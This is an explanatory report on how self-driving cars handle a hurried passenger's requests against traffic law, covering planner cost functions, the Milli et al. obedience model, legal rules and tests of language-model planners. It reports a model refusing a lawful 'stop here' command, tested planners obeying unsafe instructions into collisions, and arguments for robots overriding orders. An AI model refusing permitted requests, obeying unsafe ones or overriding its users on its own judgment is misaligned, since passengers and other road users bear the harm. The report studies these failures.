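# Self-driving cars under time pressure: passenger instructions, traffic law and unavoidable collisions

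## What is the fastest-route problem, and how does a self-driving car make decisions?

The fastest-route problem is the question of what a self-driving car should do when a passenger asks it to arrive as soon as possible and the quickest way there would break the law or endanger someone. The best-known illustration comes from Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. If you tell a "super-AI car" to get to the airport as fast as possible, he said, it will, but you will arrive "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit". The columnist David Pogue quoted him in October 2015 in Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?*

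Tegmark's concern was that a machine that does exactly what its owner tells it can still produce a result nobody wanted. When Pogue raised the idea of built-in safeguards like Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, Tegmark replied that almost all of Asimov's stories about the laws are about how they go wrong. In Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, which ran the same month, he illustrated the problem with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Tegmark (2017) continued the car story in *Friendly AI*, where the passenger protests that this was not what he wanted, and the car can fairly answer, "That's what you asked for." He concluded that a machine has to learn the many preferences people never state because they consider them obvious, such as a dislike of vomiting. He used the car to illustrate a problem with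 much more powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute's undated page *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* presents it alongside the example of a superintelligent system that wrecks an ecosystem while carrying out a geoengineering project.

Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, described the problem slightly differently. In *How Powerful AI Technology Can Lead to Unforeseen Disasters*, Vanian (2017) quoted him at a panel the institute hosted in San Francisco: "What we're seeing here are robots pursuing human-generated goals in unconstrained ways." Kuipers explained that people set the goal, but the robot makes many smaller decisions in pursuing it, and its programmers may not have considered all of them. His example was the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods; he cited no real robot that had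 done this kind of harm. A later article by Kuipers, *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, opens with the worry about robots "unconstrained by morality or ethics".

These two diagnoses suggest different repairs. If the car misunderstood the passenger, it needs to understand better what people mean, but if it lacked constraints, it needs limits that hold whatever the passenger means. Engineers of actual driving software have relied mostly on limits because of how they divide up the work.

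### The layers of driving software

*A Survey of Motion Planning and Control Techniques for Self-driving Urban Vehicles* (Paden, Čáp and colleagues, 2016) describes a hierarchy of four decision-making layers, each passing a narrower task to the one below. Conventional self-driving cars do not work out their steering directly from a verbal instruction.

A self-driving car's highest-level decision is which route to take. The software treats the road network as a graph, a set of points joined by links, in which each stretch of road has a numerical weight, and it looks for the path to the destination with the lowest total weight. Textbook search methods are impractical on maps with millions of links, but newer algorithms process the map once in advance and then find the best route across a continent in milliseconds.

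The next layer chooses a manoeuvre, such as following the lane, changing lanes or waiting at a junction, and applies the rules of the road. When the car reaches a stop line, for example, this layer commands a stop, monitors the other vehicles and pedestrians, and lets the car go when its turn comes. Most teams in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government contest for driverless vehicles in a mock city, built this layer as a finite state machine, a fixed list of behaviours with conditions for switching between them.

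The third layer turns the manoeuvre into a trajectory, a planned path with a speed at each point. In Autoware, an open-source driving system, a trajectory usually covers the next ten seconds in steps of a tenth of a second, according to its *Planning component design* documentation. The control layer then works the steering, throttle and brakes to follow the trajectory, and corrects the car's small deviations from it. *Automated and Connected Driving* (2024) calls the three planning layers long-, medium- and short-term planning.

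The lower layers, planning and control, run far more often than the top one, routing. In version 2.0 of Apollo, the driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu, the software computes a route on request, and again if the car cannot follow its current one. Planning and control run on fixed timers. The sample controller in Autoware's *Task scheduling* recomputes its commands every 30 milliseconds. Recent research systems work at similar rates. *Beyond Planning* (2026), for example, budgets 50 milliseconds for a whole cycle, of which perception takes about 16. Much of this recomputation changes nothing. FrenetiX, a research planner tested in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), produces a new trajectory at every control cycle even when the old one would do. At ten plans a second, a twenty-minute trip to the airport involves 12,000 trajectories and perhaps a single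 route.

### What a planner computes

The planner is the part of the software that chooses the path and speed for the next few seconds. It compares possible trajectories by means of a cost function, a formula that gives each one a score, and takes the one with the lowest. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, give the general form:

$$\min_{u_1,\dots,u_{N-1}} J,\qquad J = c_{end}(x_N)+\sum_{i<N} c_i(x_i,u_i)$$

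$$\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\qquad x_i\in\Omega_{free}$$

with upper and lower limits on every $x_i$ and $u_i$. Here $x_i$ is the state of the car at step $i$ (its position, speed and so on), $u_i$ is the command at that step, $f$ is the physics that carries the car from one state to the next, and $\Omega_{free}$ is the set of states in which it is not colliding with anything. $J$ is the total cost, which adds up a cost $c_i$ for each step and a cost $c_{end}$ for the state in which the trajectory finishes. The lines under the minimum are hard constraints: no trajectory that breaks one is eligible, however good its score. Everything inside $J$ is open to trade, so a trajectory can do badly on one term and win by doing well on another. A soft constraint is a condition that the programmer has moved into $J$, where breaking it has a price.

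A real example makes this less abstract. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner*, first choose a path $f(s)$, the car's sideways position at each distance $s$ along the road, by adding up three costs:

$$C_{total}=C_{smooth}+C_{obs}+C_{guidance}$$

The smoothness cost increases as the path's bends get sharper and begin more suddenly. The guidance cost is $\int (f(s)-g(s))^2\,ds$, where $g(s)$ is normally the centre of the lane, so it grows as the car strays from the middle. The obstacle cost is zero beyond a certain distance from an object, rises as the gap narrows, and jumps to a very large value inside a safety buffer. Suppose a van has parked partly in the lane. Driving straight on keeps the smoothness and guidance costs at their lowest but takes the car into the buffer, which makes the total very large. A huge swerve clears the van but greatly increases the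 other two costs. A gentle detour will usually have the lowest total. A second optimisation then chooses a speed for each point of the path.

Fan and colleagues treat traffic regulations as a "non-negotiable hard constraint" rather than one of the three costs, while decisions to yield, overtake or edge past an obstacle remain negotiable.

For Tegmark's car, $J$ contains only elapsed time, and the constraints don't include traffic law. The passenger vomits because $J$ has no smoothness term, and helicopters chase the car because it isn't constrained to obey the law.

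### Where "fastest route" goes

An ordinary request for the fastest route affects only the top layer, route planning. In the scheme of Paden and colleagues, the passenger's destination enters at this layer, and the layers below receive only a sequence of waypoints. Autoware's planning software accepts a destination, intermediate checkpoints and a maximum speed, but it has no input for urgency. A separate module calculates the highest speed that the traffic rules allow. The request can therefore make the route planner compare roads by travel time instead of distance, for example, and the car may take the ring road instead of the city centre. It then drives the ring road as it would for a passenger who was not in a hurry. A car built like this could not behave as the one in the airport story does, because the passenger's urgency never reaches the software that sets the speed.

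Paden and colleagues found in 2016 that the boundaries between these layers were already blurred, and machine learning has blurred them further, although Hu and colleagues still describe the sequence of route, behaviour and trajectory as widely adopted. Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end neural network that turns camera images into driving commands, after finding that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. At Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, a single learned component now predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own trajectories, as Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains.

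A separate check still enforces the limits. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an independent onboard layer that tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop". This is the company's own account, and it gives no figures for how often the layer intervenes or what it misses. Autoware also keeps a separate check when users replace its rule-based planner with a learned one. The route planner above it and the validator below it keep running, and a passenger's request would still go to the route planner first.

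### Assistance, automation and stopping safely

Whether any of this matters depends on who is driving. The engineering standard SAE J3016, summarised by Paden and colleagues, grades vehicles from 0 to 5. At level 0 a human does everything. Levels 1 and 2 cover driver-assistance systems, from adaptive cruise control to software that handles both steering and speed, but the human must supervise throughout and stays responsible. A level 3 vehicle drives itself under certain conditions but needs a human to take over when it reaches its limits. A level 4 vehicle also drives itself under certain conditions, but it keeps itself safe even if nobody responds to a request to take over. A level 5 vehicle would drive itself everywhere.

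In this report, an automated vehicle is one whose software does all the driving within set conditions without human supervision, which in practice means level 4. A driver in a hurry who has only driver assistance can press the accelerator and is responsible for doing so. A passenger in an automated vehicle can only make a request, and the designers have to decide in advance what effect it can have. Waymo argues that companies cannot reach level 4 by gradually improving a driver-assistance system, and calls that path a "false summit". Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, but the difference in responsibility exists whichever path a company takes.

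A self-driving car's operational design domain is the set of roads, areas, weather conditions and speeds for which the developer designed the system. If the fastest route to the airport uses a road outside that domain, the car must not take it, even when traffic is light. Autoware has an optional module that stops the vehicle before any lane that the map marks as out of bounds.

Problems can also arise inside the domain, such as a sensor failure or fog. With no human to take the wheel, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state in which it waits for help. Autoware's software chooses between an emergency stop, a comfortable stop and pulling over to the shoulder based on how serious the fault is, regardless of whether the passenger has a flight to catch. Stopping can also be dangerous, much more so in a live motorway lane than on the shoulder.

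### Four conflicts in one example

Discussions of the hurried passenger often run together four conflicts that have little in common beyond the car.

In Tegmark's own example, the passenger says "as fast as possible" but means something like "quickly, the way a good taxi driver would do it". The only problem is the gap between her words and her meaning, so once the software interprets her correctly, nobody disagrees.

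A passenger may also knowingly want the car to break the law. For example, he may be about to miss his flight and want the car to do 80 km/h where he knows the limit is 50. Better interpretation wouldn't help, because the software has already interpreted his request correctly and the law still forbids it. Resolving this conflict depends on what authority a passenger has. The helicopters in the airport story involve both misinterpretation and a conflict with the law, since hardly anyone wants a police chase but many people would accept a little speeding.

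Traffic law and safety can conflict even when the car has no passenger. If a lorry drifts into the car's lane and the only clear space lies across a solid line, obeying the rule is more dangerous than breaking it. A planner that treats every traffic rule as a hard constraint cannot use that space. A passenger's hurry would not strengthen the case for crossing.

The last conflict is between one person's safety and another's, and people usually introduce it through the trolley problem. In the philosopher Philippa Foot's original version, published in 1967, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one track to another. Five people are working on the first track and one on the second, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it takes. Foot asked why most people would have the driver steer towards the one, but would condemn a judge for having an innocent man executed to stop a mob from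 killing five hostages.

Replacing the tram with a car produces an unavoidable-collision dilemma, in which every available action harms someone and the vehicle must choose whom. Philosophers and engineers dispute how much such cases matter for real cars. In the notation of Hu and colleagues, the dilemma begins only when no possible sequence of commands keeps the car inside $\Omega_{free}$. The airport run is very different, because a passenger who wants to go faster on an open road is asking the car to give up a trajectory that harms nobody.

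## How should the car interpret "as fast as possible"?

When a passenger says "the airport, as fast as possible", the software has to turn that goal into something a planner can compute. It can do this in at least four ways.

It can take the words literally and minimise travel time without any limit. This is Tegmark's car, and nobody proposes to build it.

The car can weigh saving time against breaking traffic law. The speed limit then becomes a soft constraint, with a penalty that increases for each mile per hour over the limit, and the car speeds whenever the minutes saved outweigh the penalty.

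The car can interpret "as fast as possible" as a request for the quickest lawful trip. It then treats the speed limit as a hard constraint, but can still respond to the passenger's hurry by choosing a faster road or accelerating more briskly up to the limit.

The car can also treat the words as evidence of what the passenger wants, and ask if it is unsure. Someone on the way to an airport probably wants to arrive in time for a flight and well enough to board it. Unlike the other three readings, which fix what the car optimises, this one is a way of finding out what to optimise, so a designer can combine it with a soft or hard speed limit.

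### A penalty tuned for ordinary trips

For example, the planner has three speeds to choose between for a 20-mile trip on a road with a 65 mph limit. It scores each speed by adding the length of the trip in minutes to a penalty of 0.3 for each mph over the limit.

| Speed | Minutes | Penalty | Cost on an ordinary trip | Cost when time counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 mph | 18.5 | 0 | 18.5 | 37.0 |
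| 75 mph | 16.0 | 3.0 | 19.0 | 35.0 |
| 90 mph | 13.3 | 7.5 | 20.8 | 34.1 |

On an ordinary trip, the planner picks a speed of 65. If "I'm in a hurry" doubles the weight on time, it picks 90. Making the speed limit a hard constraint rules out 75 and 90, so the planner picks 65 in both cases.

An engineer could test the penalty of 0.3 on thousands of ordinary trips, never see the car speed, and conclude that the software obeys the limit. In fact the penalty is barely large enough. Let the planner pick any speed $v$ from 65 mph upwards, and let $w$ be the weight on time. The cost is

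$$C(v)=w\cdot\frac{1200}{v}+0.3\,(v-65)$$

where $1200/v$ is the number of minutes that 20 miles takes at $v$ mph. Setting the derivative to zero gives a lowest cost at $v=\sqrt{4000w}$. With $w=1$ that comes to 63 mph, which is below the limit, so the car stays at 65. With $w=2$ it comes to 89 mph. The car starts to speed once $w$ passes 1.06, so a passenger's words need to raise the weight on time by only 6%. A longer trip has the same effect. Over 40 miles the minutes double on their own, and the planner picks 90 for a passenger who never mentioned being late.

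A larger penalty raises this threshold but doesn't remove it. Keeping the car at 65 takes a penalty of about 0.57 per mph if time counts double, and about 0.85 if it counts triple. Engineers could cap the weight that a passenger's words add to time and set the penalty high enough to prevent speeding even at the cap, but that amounts to a hard constraint on speeding. A penalty also lets the passenger's saved minutes offset a crash risk that grows with speed and that other people share. Cases like the drifting lorry, where the only safe path crosses a solid line, are a better argument for soft constraints, but ranking the rules by priority can handle them without giving the passenger's hurry any weight.

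*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) describes a planner, built at TU Delft, that works much like the example. A large language model reads the passenger's request, then sets a target speed and six weights in the planner's cost function, each on a scale of 1 to 10. The cost function has terms for lane-keeping, target speed, steering, smoothness and collision risk, but none for traffic law. "I'm feeling dizzy" produced a target of 10 metres per second (36 km/h), "I am running late" produced 15 (54 km/h), and "We are very late, please be quick" produced 20 (72 km/h). The weight on keeping to the target speed rose from 5 for the dizzy passenger to 9 for the very late one, and the weight on gentle acceleration fell from 7 to 2. The language model cannot change the cost function's very steep penalty on any trajectory whose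 estimated collision probability exceeds a threshold.

The "very late" settings saved the passenger little time. In a simulated merge into traffic, the car took 10.0 seconds with them and 10.2 with the "dizzy" settings, because the surrounding vehicles set the pace. In a second test, on a motorway ramp, the simulated car hit a vehicle that would not give way. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues had given the language model a description of a car that had already merged and faced no immediate collision risk, but the planner used the resulting weights from the start of the manoeuvre. Like the penalty of 0.3, these weights failed when used outside the situation they suited.

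### Words as evidence

The formal case for looking behind an order comes from Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?* They model a person who knows what she values and a robot that does not. An action $a$ in situation $s$ is worth $\theta^T\phi(s,a)$ to her. Here $\phi$ lists the features of the action, which for a taxi ride might be minutes, jolts and fare, and $\theta$ gives how much she cares about each. At every step she gives an order, and the robot decides whether to follow it. She tends to give good orders but makes mistakes, so she orders $a$ with a probability proportional to

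$$\exp\left(Q(s,a;\theta)/\beta\right)$$

where $Q$ is the value of the action to her and $\beta$ measures how error-prone she is. When $\beta$ is close to zero she nearly always gives the best order, and when it is very large her orders are random.

One robot always obeys. Another estimates $\theta$ from all her orders so far and takes whichever action is best under that estimate. Milli and colleagues prove that the second robot, if it estimates $\theta$ in the ideal way, does at least as well on average as the first. This is because following the order is always one of the actions it compares, so it disobeys only when another action is better for her under its estimate. It must sometimes disobey to do better than the obedient robot, and the two do equally well only if she never makes a mistake.

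Suppose a passenger has asked for a gentle ride on fifty trips and today says "as fast as possible". A car that follows this instruction literally takes the bends at the limit of its tyres' grip. A car that estimates her preferences weighs today's evidence that she is late against the fifty earlier requests, which are evidence that she dislikes being thrown about, so it will probably drive faster on the straights and still slow down for the bends.

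The proof assumes that the robot's model includes everything that matters to the person giving orders. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, Milli and colleagues removed some features from the robot's model, and it could then do worse than a robot that just obeyed. A car that considered only travel time would have this problem. If a passenger ordered it to take the second-fastest of three roads because that road had fewer potholes, the car would overrule her every time, because whatever weight it gave to travel time, it would rank either the fastest or the slowest road best. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. It made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but the robot still did better than a purely obedient one.

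The paper therefore recommends giving robots models with too many features rather than too few. It also recommends a trial period, such as the first ten orders, in which the robot obeys and checks how often its own estimate would have agreed with the order. If they disagree often, the robot's model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but for now they should err on the side of obedience. In its examples, a car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

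This model deals well with the risk of making the late passenger vomit, but not with the police helicopters, because it includes only her values and leaves out other road users and the law. A car that estimated $\theta$ perfectly would still do 90 mph for a passenger who really preferred it, and the advice to err towards obedience would make this problem worse. Inferring what the passenger wants therefore cannot replace the hard constraint. The car should do both, by working out what she wants and then finding the lawful trip that gives her most of it.

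Inference can also go wrong in more ordinary ways. *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026) describes a system that infers a passenger's intent from signs such as posture and gaze and passes it to the planner. In one example, the passenger is anxious, has back or joint pain, distrusts the car, and keeps checking a phone or watch on the way to a school. The example pairs this passenger with an "aggressive" driving objective, which fits the watch-checking, but the back pain and distrust seem to call for the opposite.

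### Asking the passenger

Asking the passenger would settle that case in a few seconds. In Milli and colleagues' model, the robot learns only from orders and can't ask questions, but several newer systems do ask. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model reduces every request to "drive faster", "drive more carefully" or "stop", then asks, "You want me to [action], is this correct?" before anything happens. The Delft planner describes the intended change in everyday language and applies it only after the passenger agrees.

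Perhaps the car should not ask the passenger to clarify every instruction. A passenger who shouts "stop", for example, should not have to confirm it. A question is worth the interruption when the possible answers lead to different rides, such as when a toll road would save six minutes. Asking may also reveal something the car needs to know, such as a medical emergency on board. But a confirmation establishes only what the passenger meant, and a passenger who knowingly wants to speed will say yes.

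### Experiments with spoken requests

Talk2Drive is one of the few systems of this kind that researchers have put in a real car. It transcribes the passenger's speech and sends it to a language model in the cloud, along with the weather, road conditions and traffic rules (*LLM4AD*, 2024). The model returns a short program that the car executes, for instance to change its target speed. Traffic law is therefore text in the model's input, which is much weaker than a constraint on what the planner may do.

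In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) ran Talk2Drive's published code on a computer with four language models. They spoke 30 commands to each model, split equally between motorway, junction and parking scenes. The fastest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, took 1.8 seconds on average from speech to action. A car at 65 mph travels more than 50 metres in that time. Claude Opus 4.5 took 3.7 seconds. Gemini 3 Flash Preview once took 105 seconds, long enough to travel about three kilometres at the same speed.

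The models' choices agreed with a simple keyword rule between 57% and 70% of the time. The rule's choice was sometimes worse than the models', so disagreement with it isn't always an error. The rule and all four models answered "Please speed up" with a lane change to the left. The most worrying reply came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered "Stop here please" by saying it could not assist with the request. Feakins and colleagues print no sample command that asks for anything unlawful, and the only refusal they show is of a request the car should have obeyed. Thirty commands per model are enough to show that such failures happen, but too few to show how often.

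Delays matter less for a fastest-route instruction than for "stop", because a passenger can say she is in a hurry before the car sets off. How the model has learned to respond to such a request matters more, and the training data have a gap. The *doScenes* (2024) dataset pairs recorded drives with instructions. Six annotators watched clips from nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 drives in Boston and Singapore, and applied what *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the "taxi test", which asks what you would say to a taxi driver to make them do what the clip shows. They wrote 3,924 annotations, about two-thirds of which refer to no particular object in the scene. *Vision and Language* (2026) describes how researchers have since given the instructions to OpenEMMA, an open-source planner, and compared its plans with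 and without them. Every instruction in the set describes something a human driver had already done, so a model can learn from it how people ask for a lane change but has few chances to learn when to refuse.

Other systems offer a choice of driving styles. *PADriver* (2025) has slow, normal and fast modes. In simulation, the fast mode covered more distance at higher speed but completed fewer runs and had a greater risk of crashing. The system in *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* also has an aggressive style, which overtakes earlier and makes faster progress, but it keeps the same safety constraints in every style. In principle, the second design is better because the passenger chooses among trajectories that have already met those constraints.

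### Do these systems refuse?

Few experiments have tested requests that a car should turn down. In *VehicleArena* (2026), a simulated city for driving agents, written rules require the in-car assistant to refuse to open the doors or boot while the car is moving or to play video while driving. A separate component blocks those actions even if the language model agrees. The rules also cover "any action that compromises vehicle safety", but they do not mention speeding, so the response to a request to go faster depends on the model's judgement.

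Two papers from October 2026 went further, and both tested vision-language-action models, which are single neural networks that take in camera images and a verbal instruction and produce a driving plan. These systems are the most exposed to the fastest-route problem because the passenger's words go straight into the network that drives the car. *SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese carmaker Li Auto has already put one into customers' cars.

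*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) first tested whether such models follow instructions. It put each model in the same simulated scene twice with opposite instructions, such as "turn left" and "go straight", both of them safe and lawful. A model that always turns left would pass half of these tests regardless of the instruction. Across six models and 64 scenes, 93.2% of the successful drives had no successful counterpart under the opposite instruction, and the best models succeeded at both in about 1% of pairs. Refusals are therefore hard to interpret, because a car that doesn't speed when asked may be ignoring instructions in general.

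The same team then tried six requests that conflicted with safety, law or physical possibility. Two were for a parking space that was already occupied, and the others were for an unsafe overtaking manoeuvre, a dangerous cut-in, following less than a second behind another car, and a speed of at least 14 metres per second (50 km/h) despite a speed restriction. The models did the forbidden thing in only three of 36 trials, but they drove safely in only seven and gave a fully correct response in three, all of them refusals. No model found the safe alternative in the cases that called for one. The team gives totals for each model and not for each request, so the results don't show how the models responded when a passenger asked for an unlawful speed.

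Xie and colleagues also tested unsafe instructions on 150 simulated routes, giving each one at the moment of danger. One told the car to stay in its lane at 8 metres per second "ignoring other factors" with an obstacle ahead. An existing model called SimLingo had 66 collisions in its default mode and 166, more than one per route, in a mode that gives priority to instructions. It still had 60 in a mode that gives priority to safety.

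Their own model, SafeDriveVLA, had 38 collisions and 9 traffic violations, while SimLingo had about 60 violations. Before planning a path, SafeDriveVLA predicts what would happen if it followed the instruction strictly, then decides whether to follow it, follow it cautiously or override it. It did not become safer just by ignoring people. On empty roads with green lights, where it should have done everything it was told, it carried out 83% of its instructions other than speed requests, compared with at most 56% for SimLingo.

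The exception was speed. SafeDriveVLA missed the requested speed by 4.3 metres per second on average, about three times SimLingo's error, partly because it doesn't use the requested speed when making predictions. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that the method gives no formal guarantee of safety. The limitation matters for a passenger in a hurry, because her request is about speed. Results like these are a good reason to check a learned planner's output independently before the car acts on it, as Waymo does.

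### What passengers can control today

Robotaxi passengers have much less influence than the passengers in these experiments. They can set or change the destination, add a stop, and ask the car to pull over, but none of these controls lets them tell the car how fast to drive.

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), lets drivers choose among named speed profiles, including "Hurry" and "Mad Max". Choosing one of these two in effect tells the system to give more weight to saving time. But the person choosing is still the responsible driver, so the setting is quite different from one offered to a robotaxi passenger, who isn't driving.

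Voice control in ordinary cars is mostly for tasks other than driving. Feakins and colleagues describe speech recognition for entertainment and information systems as well established, while published work on steering or accelerating by voice is still exploratory.

A passenger can also have too little control. On 9 December 2024, Mike Johns, an AI consultant, was on his way to a flight from Phoenix when his Waymo began circling a car park. It went round eight times, Lake (2025) reported in *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control*. A support agent suggested over the speakers that there was a "routing issue", but told him that she could not control the car and asked him to use his phone app. He said, "I got a flight to catch," and that he couldn't get out. Waymo said in Fox LA's *Waymo passenger almost misses flight after car drives in circles* that its support team did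 stop the circling, that the delay lasted just over five minutes, and that a software update later fixed the fault.

Nobody was hurt, and Johns narrowly caught his flight. His case is almost the reverse of Tegmark's. The car stopped taking him where he wanted to go, rather than pursuing his goal too zealously, and he had no quick way to make it stop. Going faster would not have helped him. A control inside the car that reliably stops it in a safe place would have helped, and unlike a speed setting, it gives a passenger little scope to endanger anyone else.

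### Who chooses the route?

In such cars, the passenger's hurry affects only the route planner, so the planner's choices matter too. In *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy*, the philosopher Fabio Fossa (2024) argues that writers on passengers' autonomy have concentrated on crash decisions and given engineers little they can use. He proposes examining the functions of current cars one at a time, and uses automated route planning as his example.

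According to Fossa, automation both gives people autonomy and takes it away. It frees their time and lets people who cannot drive get around, but only if they hand over the decisions about when to speed up, slow down or give way. He also draws on the philosopher John Danaher, who asks of a tool that makes choices for people whether they can still choose sensible means to their ends, have an adequate range of options, and are free from manipulation.

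A route planner can obey the law and get a passenger to her flight on time, yet withhold information she needs to choose a route. If it shows only the quickest route, a passenger who would accept four extra minutes to avoid a motorway never learns that she could. If the operator sends cars past businesses that pay for the traffic, she has no way of knowing that either. Asking to go "as fast as possible" does not give the car permission to make all these decisions for her, because she may only have meant that she is late.

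Letting the passenger choose the route also does less harm than letting her override any other decision the software makes. If she picks the coast road over the motorway, she usually just arrives a few minutes later, whereas overriding the car's speed may put other people at risk. The planner could show her two or three lawful routes with their arrival times before the car pulls away, so she can decide how much of a hurry she is in.

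## What does the law require when an instruction conflicts with a traffic rule?

A passenger can choose between two lawful routes without raising a legal problem, but the German, British, European and American rules all give no weight to an instruction to drive at 80 km/h where the limit is 50. Under these rules, the vehicle, or the company behind it, is expected to obey traffic law even when a passenger is in a hurry. The rules differ more on what the car should do when obeying a traffic rule would stop it from proceeding, and on who is legally responsible when it breaks one.

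### Germany: stop, then ask a human

In 2021 Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in operating areas approved by local authorities. Section 1e requires such a vehicle to follow traffic rules by itself. If it can't continue its trip without breaking traffic law, it must put itself into a minimal risk condition. The government proposed this rule in its bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). Parliament's research service still listed it among the vehicle's duties in May 2026, in the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Autonomes Fahren* (2026).

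The rule requires the car to stop when it has no lawful way to continue, for instance because a traffic light has stuck on red. A passenger's request for something illegal does not by itself require a stop. A car told to do 80 in a 50 zone can lawfully continue at 50, so it should.

The stopped car then proposes a manoeuvre that would let it continue and sends the data needed to judge it to the technical supervisor, a person outside the vehicle who can approve the manoeuvre or switch off the self-driving function. If the supervisor approves, the car carries out the manoeuvre itself. The official reasons for the bill give the stuck light and using the oncoming lane to pass a crashed car as examples. They describe the supervisor as approving, for a specific situation, a manoeuvre that would break a rule if considered apart from that situation.

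The supervisor does not drive the car or watch it constantly, and may be responsible for several vehicles at once. The supervisor must be a natural person rather than an institution, because the government did not want a company's internal organisation to interfere with the supervisor's duties. If a manoeuvre that the supervisor orders would endanger anyone, the car must not carry it out and must enter the minimal risk condition. The bill requires the vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it, to store data on each approval, on the car's speed and on commands sent to it from outside.

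So a German passenger has no part in deciding whether the car may depart from a rule, but she can end the trip. The bill let only the supervisor deactivate the vehicle, but the act as passed also lets occupants do so. Once deactivated, the car must stop in the safest place it can find and turn on its hazard lights. Parliament also expanded the definition of the minimal risk condition to include the safety of the people in the car. The bill's definition had covered only other road users and third parties.

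This arrangement suits problems that can wait. The official reasons exclude brief disturbances during driving, which the vehicle must handle by itself. If a lorry drifts into the car's lane, for example, the car relies on the accident-avoidance system that section 1e also requires, not on the supervisor. That system must not weigh lives by personal features such as age.

Strict obedience to traffic rules can hold up an automated vehicle in ordinary traffic. When something blocks one lane of a road with a solid centre line, human drivers let one another past, but the automated vehicle may have to stop and wait for approval. The government acknowledged this problem and predicted in its official reasons that early systems would not manage all such situations alone. If a vehicle cannot follow the rules at a particular place, such as a level crossing without barriers, its operating area excludes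 that place.

### Great Britain: careful, competent and mostly lawful

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle to pass a "self-driving test" before it is authorised for the road. The vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, "safely and legally". The act defines "legally" as travelling with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. This is looser than a hard constraint in a planner. Parliament accepted that an authorised car will sometimes break a rule, and left the government to decide how often is acceptable.

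The act also requires a statement of safety principles, which must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent" human drivers. British courts already apply this standard to people. Driving is dangerous if it falls far below what is expected of a competent and careful driver, and careless if it merely falls below. The standard is higher than the behaviour of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

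The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out ten draft principles. The first is that self-driving vehicles should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, including speed limits, signs, road markings and temporary restrictions. This goes further than the law, because much of the Highway Code is advice that a driver can ignore without committing an offence.

Under the tenth principle, any comparison with human drivers, and any data derived from them, should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and "follow traffic rules". A company therefore could not easily justify a car that does 80 mph on a motorway with a 70 limit by showing that most of the surrounding traffic does the same, because it would have to compare its car with the drivers who keep to 70.

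The draft doesn't rank the ten principles. A car that crosses a solid line to avoid the drifting lorry goes against the first principle, on traffic law, but follows the third, which calls for timely action to avoid or minimise harm. Officials would have to weigh the two when deciding whether to authorise the car. The late passenger's case raises no similar conflict, because none of the principles concerns arriving sooner.

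In an earlier government consultation, 56% of respondents supported the "competent and careful" standard and 39% opposed it. Some wanted a higher standard, others doubted that the cars could meet this one, and many did not understand what it meant for a machine. The Dutch vehicle authority defines the standard more concretely for automated lane-keeping systems, as a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The British draft relies on observable behaviour instead of a target number of crashes, partly because small early fleets would not produce enough data to show whether they had met a target.

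Britain has settled the standard in statute, but in late 2026 the principles were still a draft. The transport minister, Simon Lightwood (2026), opened the consultation on 17 June in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. It ran until 9 September, and the government plans to put a final statement before Parliament in 2027 (British Insurance Brokers' Association, 2026). Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary papers, gives late 2027 as the date for the full regulatory framework.

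### The EU and the United Nations

European regulators control vehicles mainly through type approval, in which an authority examines a design and then lets the manufacturer sell every vehicle built to it. This works well for brakes and headlights, but compliance with traffic rules is harder to check this way. The rules vary between countries and sometimes between cities, so an engineer cannot establish with a single assessment that a car obeys them everywhere.

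The EU tied approval of automated driving systems to where they would operate. Under draft rules from the European Commission (2021), the manufacturer lists the member states and specific areas where an assessment has shown that the vehicle complies with local traffic rules. The final version, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, requires the system to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates. The regulation has been in force since 2022, but as of May 2026 a manufacturer could get EU approval for level 4 vehicles only as a small series, limited to 1,500 a year, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

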